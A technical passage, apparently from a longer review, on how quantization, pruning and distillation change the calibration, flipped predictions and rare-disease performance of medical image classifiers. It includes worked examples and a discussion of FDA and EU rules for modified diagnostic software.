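Later studies measured the link between margins and flips more closely, mostly outside image classification. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that a developer can train it to prefer the better ones. Choosing between two scores resembles a two-class diagnosis. The paper treats the quantization error in the margin as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. If σ is the typical size of that noise and m is the original margin, then

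probability of a flip = Φ(−m / σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The probability is 50% for a margin of zero, 16% for a margin of one σ and 2.3% for two. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had an original margin below two σ. One 4-bit model changed 2.68% of its decisions while its accuracy fell by only 0.34 points. The formula failed for some language models that write out their judgements. In the worst case it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, and 37.6% did, many of them with margins of three to five σ.

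*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a compact model that chooses among fixed options, reports that the full-precision margin alone separated flipped from unflipped decisions with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.99. The margin was below one for 4% of items that resembled the model's usual data and 59% of items from public test sets, and the same conversion flipped more decisions on the public sets.

Poor images have a similar effect. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) compares clean photographs with heavily corrupted versions. Corruption reduced a full-precision image classifier's average margin from 3.78 to 2.05, but changed the rounding error inside the quantized network by about 3% at most. If tissue images behave the same way, a badly focused microscope would make flips more common with little change in rounding error.

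A developer can count flips on unlabelled images, because the count needs only the two models' answers. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* similarly compares a classifier's outputs before and after 8-bit conversion to pick out less reliable answers. An overall limit on flips may be too loose. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026), a check on accuracy and flips accepted 4-bit classifiers of handwritten digits, while a stricter check that also measured how far the boundaries between classes had moved accepted only 8-bit ones. On new images, 0.94% of answers flipped under the looser check and 0.22% under the stricter one.

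### What a fitted temperature cannot repair

Temperature scaling doesn't change an image's predicted class, so it cannot correct a label that has flipped. In the last row of the earlier table, the outputs are 1.5 and 1.7 and the label has flipped to "inflamed". Dividing them by a temperature of 2 gives 0.75 and 0.85, which lowers the confidence but leaves the label wrong.

Yang and colleagues measured this on 4-bit language models answering six sets of multiple-choice questions. On average, the converted models agreed with the originals on 82% of questions, and a version of temperature scaling left that figure unchanged. Fitting the best temperature for each model and question set improved the ECE, but every flip remained. Corrections with more adjustable numbers can change answers, but they don't restore the original ones. One raised accuracy from 68.3% to 70.3% but reduced agreement with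 the originals to 78%. If a hospital tested the full-precision model, its results therefore describe a model that gives different answers from the one in the device.

Flips alone do not explain why temperature scaling failed to close the confidence gap in Kuang and Wong's smallest networks. Another obstacle is that one number can't correct errors that differ between groups of patches. Suppose a damaged nine-class network is right 40% of the time whether its confidence is 0.95 or 0.50, and that half of its answers fall into each group. (For simplicity, the eight losing classes have equal outputs.)

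| | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second half | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| ECE | 0.325 | 0.10 | |

A temperature of 3 corrects the first group exactly but makes the second badly underconfident. No other temperature brings the ECE below 0.10. If rounding has destroyed the relation between a network's confidence and its chance of being right, rescaling the confidence cannot restore it.

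### A study that found no harm

Misra, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) reported a very different result in *Uncovering the Hidden Cost of Model Compression*. They tested two small vision transformers, DeiT-T and Swin-T, which process an image as a sequence of small squares, and compared 32-bit versions with versions that used 4, 3 and 2 bits for both weights and layer outputs. Across seven image datasets, which included traffic signs, satellite photographs and pets but no medical images, the ECE stayed level or fell as the number of bits decreased. Pruned networks in the same study had a higher ECE than unpruned ones.

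One possible explanation is how the networks reached low precision. Kuang and Wong rounded an already trained network, whereas Misra and colleagues used versions that their developers had trained at low precision using distillation. These 4-bit versions were more accurate than the 32-bit originals on the photographs they were trained on, so the conversion had not damaged them as it had damaged the tissue classifiers.

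Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) offer the best test of this explanation in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*. They quantized ten models that classify an image by matching it to written class names, using eight methods that work after training and eight that involve training. Among the conversions they counted as successful, quantizing after training generally raised the ECE, while training with quantization lowered it by about 5% relative to the full-precision model. The direction of these changes fits the explanation, but the benefit of training is modest. Nguyen and Hy also conclude from their review of medical imaging studies that training with quantization is more reliable.

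Misra and colleagues' method of reusing the networks may also have repaired the networks' confidence. They left the weights unchanged and trained a border of extra pixels around each image, so that a network built for one set of classes could sort images into another. Because this training came after quantization, it could have compensated for some of the rounding errors. But the pruned networks went through the same procedure and their calibration still got worse, so it doesn't repair every kind of damage.

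The result is also partly explained by what ECE measures, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy. As the number of bits fell, the quantized transformers became both less accurate and less confident, so the gap stayed small. On some image sets, the 2-bit DeiT-T was more than ten percentage points less accurate than the other versions. Its confidence reflected that loss fairly well, which is useful if a device refers uncertain cases, but the device would have to refer many more of them.

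The networks' original training data also mattered. Bouguerra and colleagues found that models trained on carefully selected images often became better calibrated after quantization, while the ECE of models trained on an unfiltered web collection rose by 49%. They suggest that rounding noise reduces overconfidence, but this fits poorly with their observation that one group of models that benefited had started out underconfident.

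The quantization method is the best-supported explanation, but none of these studies compares the two methods on the same tissue classifier. Bouguerra and colleagues also used 8 bits in their main calibration comparison, where nearly 40% of runs had a lower ECE than the original, while Kuang and Wong saw their worst results at 4 bits. The two studies therefore conflict less at 8 bits than their conclusions suggest.

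Bouguerra and colleagues also refitted the single number that scales the models' outputs, a form of temperature scaling. The quantized models' average ECE fell to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% at full precision. This comparison favours the quantized models because the full-precision models kept their original scale. The result still shows that temperature scaling works well on networks that quantization has left largely intact.

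### Mixed results in language models

Most of the calibration studies since 2025 concern language models, which produce confidence scores differently from image classifiers. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, report that 4-bit models had higher calibration error than the originals in 41 of 48 measurements. The increases reached 48% for one model but never exceeded 3% for another.

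The two measures, the Brier score and an upper limit on calibration error, depend on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that always states a confidence equal to its accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but if its accuracy and confidence both fall from 70% to 60%, its Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.24 and the upper limit rises from 0.42 to 0.48. Some of the 41 increases may therefore reflect lost accuracy.

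Other researchers found that quantization did not consistently improve or worsen calibration. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7b became better calibrated at 8 bits and gave mixed results at 4, while Phi-2's calibration was stable or better at 4 bits and erratic at 8. Yang and colleagues found that common 4-bit methods worsened the ECE in 58% to 67% of comparisons and reduced accuracy in 76% to 85%.

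A large rise in ECE can also be misleading. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) re-examines a tiny model whose ECE rose by 0.154 at 4 bits on yes-or-no questions. The model was close to guessing both before conversion (AUC 0.52) and after it (AUC 0.55). Quantization had mainly cut its share of "yes" answers from 58% to 19%, when the true share was 62%. After the researchers corrected for that bias, the ECE was 0.031 lower than before conversion. The same caution applies to Kuang and Wong's smallest networks. If a network has lost most of its ability to tell tissues apart, its ECE depends largely on which label it predicts most often.

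In language models, the choice of scoring method can affect calibration more than quantization does. Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, had language models sort sentences from medical abstracts into five categories at 16, 8 and 4 bits. A language model splits each category name into several pieces and scores each piece, so a researcher can either add the scores or average them. Switching from the sum to the average nearly tripled one model's calibration error and cut another's by more than half, while quantization had mixed effects. An image classifier produces one output per class, so this choice doesn't arise, and the disagreement among language-model studies is only weak evidence about tissue patches.

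*Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) is the closest match to Kuang and Wong's result. It tests two models that answer questions about pictures and finds that accuracy fell and ECE rose as bit width decreased. Accuracy at 4 bits stayed within about two points of the 16-bit version, but the confidence scores became unstable at 3 bits.

### Medical images at low precision

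The most detailed recent figures for medical images come from segmentation networks, so the ECE is calculated over pixels instead of patients. *Reliability-Preserving Compression for Deployable Medical Image Segmentation* gives results for networks quantized after training.

| Images | ECE at 32 bits | ECE at 8 bits | ECE at 4 bits | Dice at 32 bits | Dice at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.114 | 0.886 | 0.881 |
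| Lung CT, COVID-19 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.365 | 0.785 | 0.651 |
| Abdominal CT | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.070 | 0.778 | 0.745 |
| Brain MRI | 0.087 | 0.085 | 0.120 | 0.733 | 0.646 |

Calibration hardly changed at 8 bits and worsened at 4 bits in all four cases, usually along with the Dice score. The exception was the prostate network, whose Dice score fell by only 0.005 at 4 bits, but its uncertainty shifted to different pixels. The rank correlation between its uncertainty and that of the original was 0.32 at 4 bits, compared with 0.94 at 8 bits, so a radiologist using the 4-bit uncertainty map to decide where to look would look in different places.

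The researchers propose choosing the number of bits layer by layer. Their procedure lowers the precision of one layer at a time, tests the whole network on a separate set of labelled images, and keeps the change only if the Dice score, the ECE and two measures of uncertainty stay within set limits. On the lung scans, this made the network 5.9 times smaller than the original with an ECE of 0.208, while uniform 8-bit conversion made it 4.0 times smaller with an ECE of 0.206. The extra reduction saves only storage, because the software that ran the networks had optimised support for 8 bits but not for 4 or 2.

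## Mammograms at 8 bits: checking a converted model before release

Those segmentation networks performed almost as well after 8-bit conversion, but some classifiers get worse, and a clinic may have no way to notice. An accuracy test needs images with confirmed diagnoses, and confirming them takes experts' time. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (Ananya Kotla and Jorge Gomez, October 2026) proposes a check that doesn't need diagnoses.

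The researchers ran their test on CBIS-DDSM, a public collection of mammograms in which radiologists have marked the tumours. The task was to label each mass or calcification (a deposit of calcium) as malignant or benign. After removing 31 patients who appeared in both the training and the test images, they had 2,780 images for development and 704 for testing.

Kotla and Gomez used three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16), all already trained to classify everyday photographs. They trained each network on the mammograms three times, with different random starting weights in its final layers and a different order of images each time. They then converted all twelve models to INT8 and ran them in true integer arithmetic on an ARM processor, the type in most phones. The table gives each network's average over its three models,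 before and after conversion.

| Network | Accuracy | AUC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.0% to 66.5% | 0.800 to 0.751 | 66.9 to 63.0 |
| VGG-16-BN | 72.4% to 70.3% | 0.784 to 0.768 | 65.7 to 62.2 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.5% to 68.5% | 0.784 to 0.721 | 65.1 to 51.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.7% to 65.3% | 0.772 to 0.732 | 61.3 to 23.7 |

The paper is inconsistent about whether these figures cover all 704 test images or only the 384 that have a tumour outline. The accuracies match the results for the 384, so one percentage point of accuracy is about four images.

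Wide ResNet-50 lost the least accuracy in conversion, only one point, but its AUC fell further than any other network's and its F1 score fell by almost 14 points.

### Missed cancers behind a modest fall in accuracy

The F1 score of ViT-B/16 fell from 61.3 to 23.7 while its accuracy fell by only 6.4 points. The formula for F1 shows how both can be true:

F1 = 2 × cancers found / (2 × cancers found + false alarms + missed cancers)

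Accuracy gives the total number of errors, so accuracy and F1 together give the number of cancers found. Per 1,000 images, a single model with ViT-B/16's average accuracy and F1 would find about 224 cancers before conversion and 54 after. It would miss 170 more cancers but raise 106 fewer false alarms, so its total errors would rise by only 64. These numbers are rough because the three converted transformers differed greatly. The standard deviation of their F1 scores was 22 points, almost as large as the average.

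The transformer's AUC fell by only 0.04, so it still ranked lesions nearly as well as before. Many of its scores had simply moved to the benign side of 0.5. Kotla and Gomez suggest that this network and Wide ResNet-50 would benefit from recalibration. Temperature scaling cannot change a label, so the correction has to add a constant b as well:

calibrated probability = sigmoid(z / T + b)

Suppose conversion lowers every logit by 1. A lesion with a probability of 0.60 has a logit of 0.41, which becomes −0.59. Its probability drops to 0.36 and its label changes to benign. Setting the bias b to 1 restores the original probability and label. A developer needs labelled images to fit b, just as for the temperature T, and neither can restore the AUC lost in conversion.

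### Comparing outputs before and after

Kotla and Gomez run each image through both versions of a network and measure how similar the two pairs of probabilities are. If p is the probability of malignancy from the FP32 model and q is the one from the INT8 model, their cosine similarity is

(p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)) / (√(p² + (1 − p)²) × √(q² + (1 − q)²))

The similarity score equals 1 when the two models give identical probabilities and 0 when each is certain of a different answer. The researchers flag a prediction as unreliable when its score is below 0.8. Each network has 1,152 predictions, from three models on 384 images.

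| Network | Flagged predictions | INT8 accuracy when flagged | INT8 accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 123 | 30.1% | 70.8% |
| VGG-16-BN | 56 | 28.6% | 72.4% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 211 | 44.5% | 73.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 114 | 26.3% | 69.6% |

Checking the INT8 model's own confidence takes less compute than measuring similarity, because it doesn't require a second model. To compare the two signals, the researchers measured how much less accurate the quarter of predictions with the lowest similarity was than the rest, then did the same for the quarter with the lowest confidence. Similarity did much better for ResNet-50 (a gap of 30.3 points against 17.4 for confidence), ViT-B/16 (31.0 against 17.6) and Wide ResNet-50 (27.9 against 15.4). The difference was small for VGG-16-BN (20.6 against 18.8), which had the fewest flagged predictions.

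### Mostly a detector of flips

An INT8 accuracy of 30% is worse than chance. In a two-class task, this can happen when conversion flips a group of answers that the original model usually got right. Exactly one model is correct whenever the two disagree, so if every answer in a group has flipped, their accuracies add up to 100%. The table shows accuracies for the flagged predictions, averaged over the three models, so they differ slightly from the pooled figures above.

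| Network | FP32 accuracy | INT8 accuracy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.1% | 30.7% | 100.8% |
| VGG-16-BN | 76.8% | 22.3% | 99.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 52.4% | 44.6% | 97.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.5% | 25.5% | 100.0% |

The sums would also be near 100% if the two models agreed and were right half the time, but the similarity formula makes that unlikely. Without a flip, similarity falls below 0.8 only if one model's confidence is under 0.57 and the other's is above 0.875. The check therefore mostly finds flips, so counting changed labels would work about as well.

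Most of the flagged cases were not especially hard for the original networks, even though low-margin answers flip most easily and are usually the hard cases. The FP32 ResNet-50 got 70.1% of the flagged cases right, close to its overall 73.0%. Wide ResNet-50 was the exception, with 52.4%.

The 0.8 limit also lets through many changes that matter to patients.

| Probability of malignancy, FP32 | Probability of malignancy, INT8 | Similarity | Effect |
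|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.22 | Label flips |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.98 | Label flips |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.94 | Same label, far more confident |
| 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.998 | Same label, but now below a 5% biopsy threshold |

The check would flag only the first row. In the first two rows, a probability p becomes 1 − p, which the check catches only if p was above 0.67 or below 0.33. In the last row, the two outputs are almost identical by this measure, but a patient who should have had a biopsy goes home without one.

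The check also cannot find errors that both models make. The INT8 versions of ResNet-50 gave 386 wrong answers in 1,152 predictions, and the check flagged only 86 of them. Among predictions with a similarity above 0.95, the INT8 models and the originals were each wrong about a quarter of the time.

Kotla and Gomez suggest telling clinicians what share of their images falls below the limit and letting them decide whether that is acceptable. In this experiment the share was a reasonable guide to the loss of AUC, with the four networks in the same order on both measures, from VGG-16-BN (5% flagged, AUC down by 0.016) to Wide ResNet-50 (18% flagged, AUC down by 0.063). Four networks are too few to establish a rule, and the share was a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. Wide ResNet-50 had the most flagged predictions but the smallest fall in accuracy, because the 94 of the 211 that its INT8 version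 got right nearly offset the 117 it got wrong.

The share also varied between training runs. The three ViT-B/16 models had the same design and used the same 500 images for range setting, yet 94 images were flagged for one model, 16 for another and 4 for the third. A good result for one converted model is therefore weak evidence about the next one made by the same recipe, so a developer has to test the exact file that will go onto the device.

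The comparison requires the full-precision model, which may not fit on the device. ResNet-50, with the layers that the researchers added, has 24.7 million weights, which take up about 99 MB at 32 bits and 25 MB at 8 bits. A device with the memory and time to run the original on every patient would not need the converted version, so the check is better suited to a developer's laboratory, where it took less than a minute per model on an ordinary processor.

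The paper contains no ECE, reliability diagram or other measure of calibration. Its comparison with confidence shows only that the INT8 models still tended to be less accurate when less confident. The networks also misclassified more than a quarter of lesions even before conversion, and stronger networks with wider margins might change fewer predictions after it.

### A release test that covers calibration

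A fuller test needs images with confirmed diagnoses from the kind of clinic that will use the device. The developer sets the pass marks, then runs the original model on a workstation and the converted model on the device. The decision threshold stays the same as in the original model's validation, because clinicians will use that threshold.

Suppose the test set has 200 cancers and 200 benign lesions, the minimum that Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite for a reliability diagram. The table counts the lesions that score above the biopsy threshold.

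| | Cancers | Benign lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold before conversion | 180 | 60 |
| Moved from above to below | 14 | 12 |
| Moved from below to above | 4 | 2 |
| Above the threshold after conversion | 170 | 50 |

Accuracy is exactly 80% before and after conversion, because the converted model misses ten more cancers but raises ten fewer false alarms. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that score above the threshold, falls from 90% to 85%. Counting the cancers that crossed the threshold in each direction helps show whether this drop is due to chance. If conversion were equally likely to move a cancer up or down across the threshold, 14 or more of the 18 moves would be downward only about 1.5% of the time.

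With 200 cancers, the 95% range for the fall in sensitivity runs from about one to nine percentage points. To show that the fall is smaller than two points, a developer would need roughly 600 cancers, even if conversion changed the result for 9% of them and produced as many new detections as new misses.

Collecting that many diagnoses is expensive, which Kotla and Gomez set out to avoid. Combining the two approaches is cheaper. Images that stay on the same side of the threshold add nothing to the difference between the models, so the developer can run both models on a large unlabelled collection and ask experts to diagnose only the images that changed sides, 32 out of 400 in the example. Those diagnoses are enough to count the cancers that the converted model newly misses and newly detects.

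Measuring calibration takes more labels, because the developer needs diagnoses for a representative sample of all cases, including those on which the models agree. A single ECE for the whole sample can also be misleading. Suppose the model gives half the lesions a 0.80 probability of malignancy, and 70% of them are cancers. It gives the other half a probability of 0.20, and 10% of them are cancers. The model overestimates the risk by ten percentage points in both halves. But its confidence is 0.80 for every lesion, because it classifies the second half as benign with a probability of 0.80. It is right for 70% of the first half and 90% of the second, or 80% overall, so an ECE that groups answers by confidence is zero.

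Calculating ECE separately for the "malignant" and "benign" answers would reveal the error as a gap of 0.10 in each group. A reliability diagram of predicted risk would also reveal it. Conversion could plausibly cause this kind of error, which appears whenever rounding pushes all the scores in one direction. If cancer is more common in the test set than at the clinic, the developer also has to adjust the scores for the clinic's lower rate before reading the diagram.

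If a converted model fails, the developer can try to repair it by fitting T and b on one set of labelled images and repeating the test on another. Reusing the same images would make the model look better than it is. If many cancers still fall below the threshold, the developer can keep more layers at higher precision or train the network with quantization.

### US rules for a changed model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A manufacturer that later changes the software must file a new 510(k) if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which is still current, gives non-binding advice on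 how to apply this rule.

The manufacturer decides whether a change needs a new submission, and keeps a record if it decides against one. In one FDA example, a manufacturer makes a laboratory analyser 20% faster by shortening the chemical reaction. This requires a new 510(k), because the shorter reaction could change a diagnosis. In another, the manufacturer gains 5% by moving samples through the machine more quickly, and only needs to document the change in its files. Conversion to INT8 resembles the shorter reaction, because the extra speed comes from changing the calculation that produces the diagnosis. A new 510(k) is also required in an example where a change to a heart monitor's algorithm alters its sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears).

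According to the FDA, a manufacturer must file a new submission if its risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, even when routine testing turns up nothing unexpected. The manufacturer must also compare each new version with the last one the agency cleared, so that several small losses cannot add up unnoticed. The FDA's guidance discusses software for new hardware platforms and rewritten core algorithms, but its list of common software changes does not include compression.

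FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) describes how a manufacturer can have changes to a device approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that lists the intended changes, the tests that each must pass and the risks involved. If FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without filing again. A significant departure from the plan probably requires a new submission, and selling the altered device without one can lead to legal action.

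The tests in such a plan resemble the release test above. FDA recommends comparing the new version with both the original device and the last modified one, against pass marks set beforehand. Manufacturers should also check that a gain in sensitivity does not cause an unacceptable loss of specificity. One of the agency's suggested questions, which comes close to covering flips, is whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on the updated model and whether it plans to tell users if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way.

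FDA's hypothetical examples include skin-lesion software that a manufacturer extends to more smartphones, and an imaging system that becomes 20% faster while its sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. A manufacturer could probably describe an INT8 conversion in the same terms. FDA lists changes to performance, inputs, compatible hardware and use in particular patient groups as suitable, but does not list compression separately. The manufacturer chooses the metrics, so a plan could specify sensitivity and specificity and omit calibration.

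In the draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), FDA asks manufacturers how they set any thresholds and whether they calibrated the model's output. It also recommends that a device's public summary describe the statistical confidence of its predictions. A manufacturer only has to explain "any calibration" it carried out, so one that did none has nothing to explain. The draft mentions calibration analysis as a possible test only for software that predicts a patient's future course.

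In its draft guidance, FDA asks manufacturers to report any differences between the model they tested and the one they release, and to assess how those differences could affect safety and effectiveness. A company that validated an FP32 network but shipped the INT8 version would have to account for the conversion. However, the draft's list of what to describe about a model includes its architecture, parameters and training but not its number format. The agency also suggests that three or more clinical sites in different parts of the United States may be appropriate for validation, a higher standard than a single public collection of mammograms. The draft is not in force, and FDA has put the final version on its B-list of lower-priority planned guidance.

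### European rules

In the European Union, independent assessors called notified bodies certify most diagnostic software. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a manufacturer needs its notified body's approval for any change to a certified device that could affect safety or performance. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need such certification. These systems need a new assessment after any change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects whether they meet the Act's requirements. As of December 2026, these duties did not yet apply to medical devices.

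The Act will require manufacturers to state a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Its technical requirements cover accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but do not specifically address calibrated confidence or compression. An INT8 conversion therefore falls under the general European rules on changes, and the manufacturer has to judge whether the converted model performs differently enough to need approval.

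## Rare diseases and small eye-screening models: pruning and distillation

Pruning a network's weights harms its recognition of diseases more when they have few training images. A pruned network can therefore stop recognising a rare disease and still pass a release test that pools all patients.

### Rare diseases decline first

Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, showed this with two public collections of chest X-rays, one with 112,120 images and 20 possible labels, the other with 257,018 images and 19. An image can have several labels, and the number of training images per label ranges from under 100 to over 70,000.

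The researchers trained a ResNet-50 network on each collection, set the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, and tested the pruned network without further training. They did this at sparsities (the share of weights set to zero) from 0 to 95%, in steps of five percentage points. They repeated the procedure with 30 networks with different random starting points, so that the results would not depend on a single unusual network.

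They measured average precision (AP) for each disease. To calculate AP, a researcher ranks the images from highest to lowest score, finds at each true case the share of images up to and including that case that show the disease, and averages those shares. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random ranking gets roughly the share of all images that show the disease.

The mean AP over all diseases first fell significantly at 65% sparsity in the first collection and 60% in the second. Holste and colleagues also recorded the sparsity at which each disease had lost 20% of its original AP. The rank correlation between that sparsity and the number of training images was 0.61 in the first collection and 0.93 in the second, so rarer diseases generally declined earlier. Rarer diseases also lost more AP at 95% sparsity, with a correlation of 0.75 in both collections. Diseases that often occur together declined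 in similar ways, even when one was much more common than the other.

The researchers then looked for the X-rays that pruning affected most. For each test image, they compared how the full and 90% sparse networks ranked the 20 labels, then picked the 5% of images where the rankings agreed least. The five rarest labels were 3 to 15 times as common in this group as in the other images.

Six radiologists each rated 40 X-rays, half of them from this group. They fully agreed with the label on 55% of the affected images and 57.5% of the others. On five-point scales, they rated the affected images slightly lower in quality (3.6 against 3.8) and higher in difficulty (2.5 against 2.05). None of these differences was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract presents them as findings.

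### Four ways to choose the weights

Holste and colleagues tested one network design and one pruning method. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the pattern holds more widely. It covered 960 configurations, combining two datasets (the first chest X-ray collection and a set of skin-lesion photographs with eight categories), two networks (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121), four pruning methods, 20 sparsity levels and three random starting points.

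| Method | Weights removed first | Training after pruning | What happened to mean AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Smallest absolute value | No | Held up, then collapsed at high sparsity |
| Random | Any | No | Fell sharply at low sparsity |
| SNIP | Least effect on the training error | Yes | Declined most gently |
| GraSP | Least useful for further training | Yes | Fell at once, then declined slowly |

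SNIP multiplies each weight by the slope of the training error with respect to that weight, and removes the weights with the smallest results. A weight of 0.50 with a slope of 0.01 scores 0.005, and a weight of 0.05 with a slope of 0.40 scores 0.020. SNIP therefore removes the larger weight first, while magnitude pruning removes the smaller one.

Performance on rare classes generally declined earlier and further under all four methods. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network learns many overlapping features for a common disease but only a few for a rare one, so removing weights is more likely to destroy a feature the rare disease depends on. They did not test this explanation.

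The comparison between methods is less clear because they pruned at different stages. SNIP and GraSP chose which weights to keep before the network had seen any medical images, and those weights then learned the task. Magnitude and random pruning removed weights from a trained classifier, which got no further training. The researchers acknowledge this difference, but their conclusion still credits SNIP's way of choosing weights. Magnitude pruning followed by more training, which is common in practice, might also have avoided the sudden collapse. On chest X-rays with ResNet-50, magnitude pruning slightly outperformed SNIP before collapsing.

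Both studies measure the relative loss of AP, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast between common and rare labels. In the first chest X-ray collection, 38% of the test images are labeled "no finding", so a random ranking gets an AP of about 0.38 for that label. If the full network gets 0.60, a 20% loss removes more than half of its advantage over chance. For a disease in 0.3% of images with an AP of 0.10, a 20% loss removes only about a fifth of that advantage. The bias is large only for the few most common labels, so it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

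Pruning also affected the heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced the answer. Khalid and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which builds its map from the gradients of a disease's score. After magnitude pruning to 95% sparsity, at least 99% of those gradients were almost zero, compared with 28% to 66% in the full networks, and the maps became faint or diffuse. A clinician who relies on the map to catch wrong answers could lose that check too. Unlike the loss of AP, this damage did not depend on how common the disease was.

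### What an average conceals

Neither study measured calibration. AP, like AUC, depends only on the order of the scores. Holste and colleagues published their code and network weights, so other researchers could measure the calibration of those networks.

Even if they had reported an overall ECE, it might have hidden the harm. Suppose a pruned network labels 50 of 10,000 images with a rare disease. Its average confidence in those answers is 0.90 but only half are right, so the gap is 0.40. The gap for the other 9,950 answers is 0.02. The average gap is

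(50 × 0.40 + 9,950 × 0.02) / 10,000 = 0.022

If the rare answers had been as well calibrated as the rest, the average would have been 0.020, a difference of 0.002 that few developers would notice.

The gap can even disappear, as in the mammogram example, where opposite errors cancelled and the ECE was zero. The same happens here if the network is slightly underconfident about common diseases at the same confidence level.

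Chest X-ray classifiers usually produce a separate probability for each disease, and a low ECE for one label can also hide a failure to detect that disease. In the test set that Khalid and colleagues used, 55 of 21,081 images show a calcified aorta. A pruned network that gave every image a probability of 0.0001 for this label would have an ECE of only 0.0025, although it could no longer detect the condition. Adding up the probabilities reveals the failure, since they total about two cases and there are 55.

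Developers who check calibration by disease have to group images by the network's output, not by the true diagnosis. Suppose 100 lesions look identical, but five are a rare cancer and the rest are benign. A network that classifies them all as benign with a confidence of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated, yet its accuracy on the five cancers is zero. The fair check is a reliability diagram of the predicted risk of that disease.

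Most direct evidence on the confidence of pruned networks comes from outside medicine. Misra and colleagues found that their quantized networks kept their calibration but their pruned ones had a higher ECE. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports that calibration error rose in two families of language models as the researchers removed more attention layers (the layers that relate words to one another), sometimes while accuracy stayed similar. A third family became better calibrated when judging whether a text is positive or negative.

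*Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (2026) shows that a developer has to fit the temperature after pruning. It tests models that answer yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture, and it prunes pieces of the image rather than weights. With the temperature from the unpruned model, the ECE was 0.178 for one pruning method and 0.124 for another. For two methods that were well calibrated without scaling, that temperature raised the ECE from below 0.01 to about 0.04. Refitting the temperature for each pruned model brought every ECE to 0.07 or less. But refitting did not make confidence better at separating wrong answers from right ones. Most of the wrong answers were "no" when the object was present, which in screening would be a missed disease.

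A few medical studies have begun to report more than accuracy. *TAP-Path* (Hasan, Yeafi and Islam, 2026) removed 8 of the 32 blocks of layers in Virchow2, a large pathology model, and discarded 30% of the image pieces partway through. On 3,859 test images of 32 cancer types, the pruned model was 88.0% accurate and the full model 86.9%. The paper also reports a Brier score of 0.18 and an AUC of 0.90 for how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy averaged over the cancer types was only 81.3%, so the model did worse on some of the rarer cancers than the overall figure suggests. The Brier score pools all the types, so it could hide poor calibration on those cancers. The pruned model still has 474 million weights, or about 1.9 GB at 32 bits, which is a lot for a bedside device.

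### What a student network copies

Several groups have used distillation to build small screening models for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Clinicians grade photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage), and a patient with grade 2 or above needs a referral.

During training, the student network minimises a loss with two parts:

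loss = α × CE + (1 − α) × T² × KL

CE = −ln(student's probability for the true grade)

KL = Σ p_k × ln(p_k / q_k)

The cross-entropy, CE, is small when the student gives the true grade a high probability. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the student's probabilities q differ from the teacher's probabilities p when both networks' logits are divided by a distillation temperature T. The number α sets the balance between the true labels and the teacher. The factor T² compensates for the KL term's weaker influence on training at higher T.

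If the teacher's logits for three grades are 6, 3 and 0, its probabilities are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. At T = 4 they become 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13, and the student can learn much more from these about how the grades resemble one another.

The KL part reaches its minimum of zero only when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's. The student's logits then match the teacher's, apart from an added constant that has no effect. When the developer removes T after training, the student gives 0.95 for the first grade, just as the teacher does. A perfect student therefore copies the teacher's errors of confidence as well as its ranking of the patients. If the teacher is right on only 80% of the images to which it gives 0.95, so is the student, even if the distillation temperature was high.

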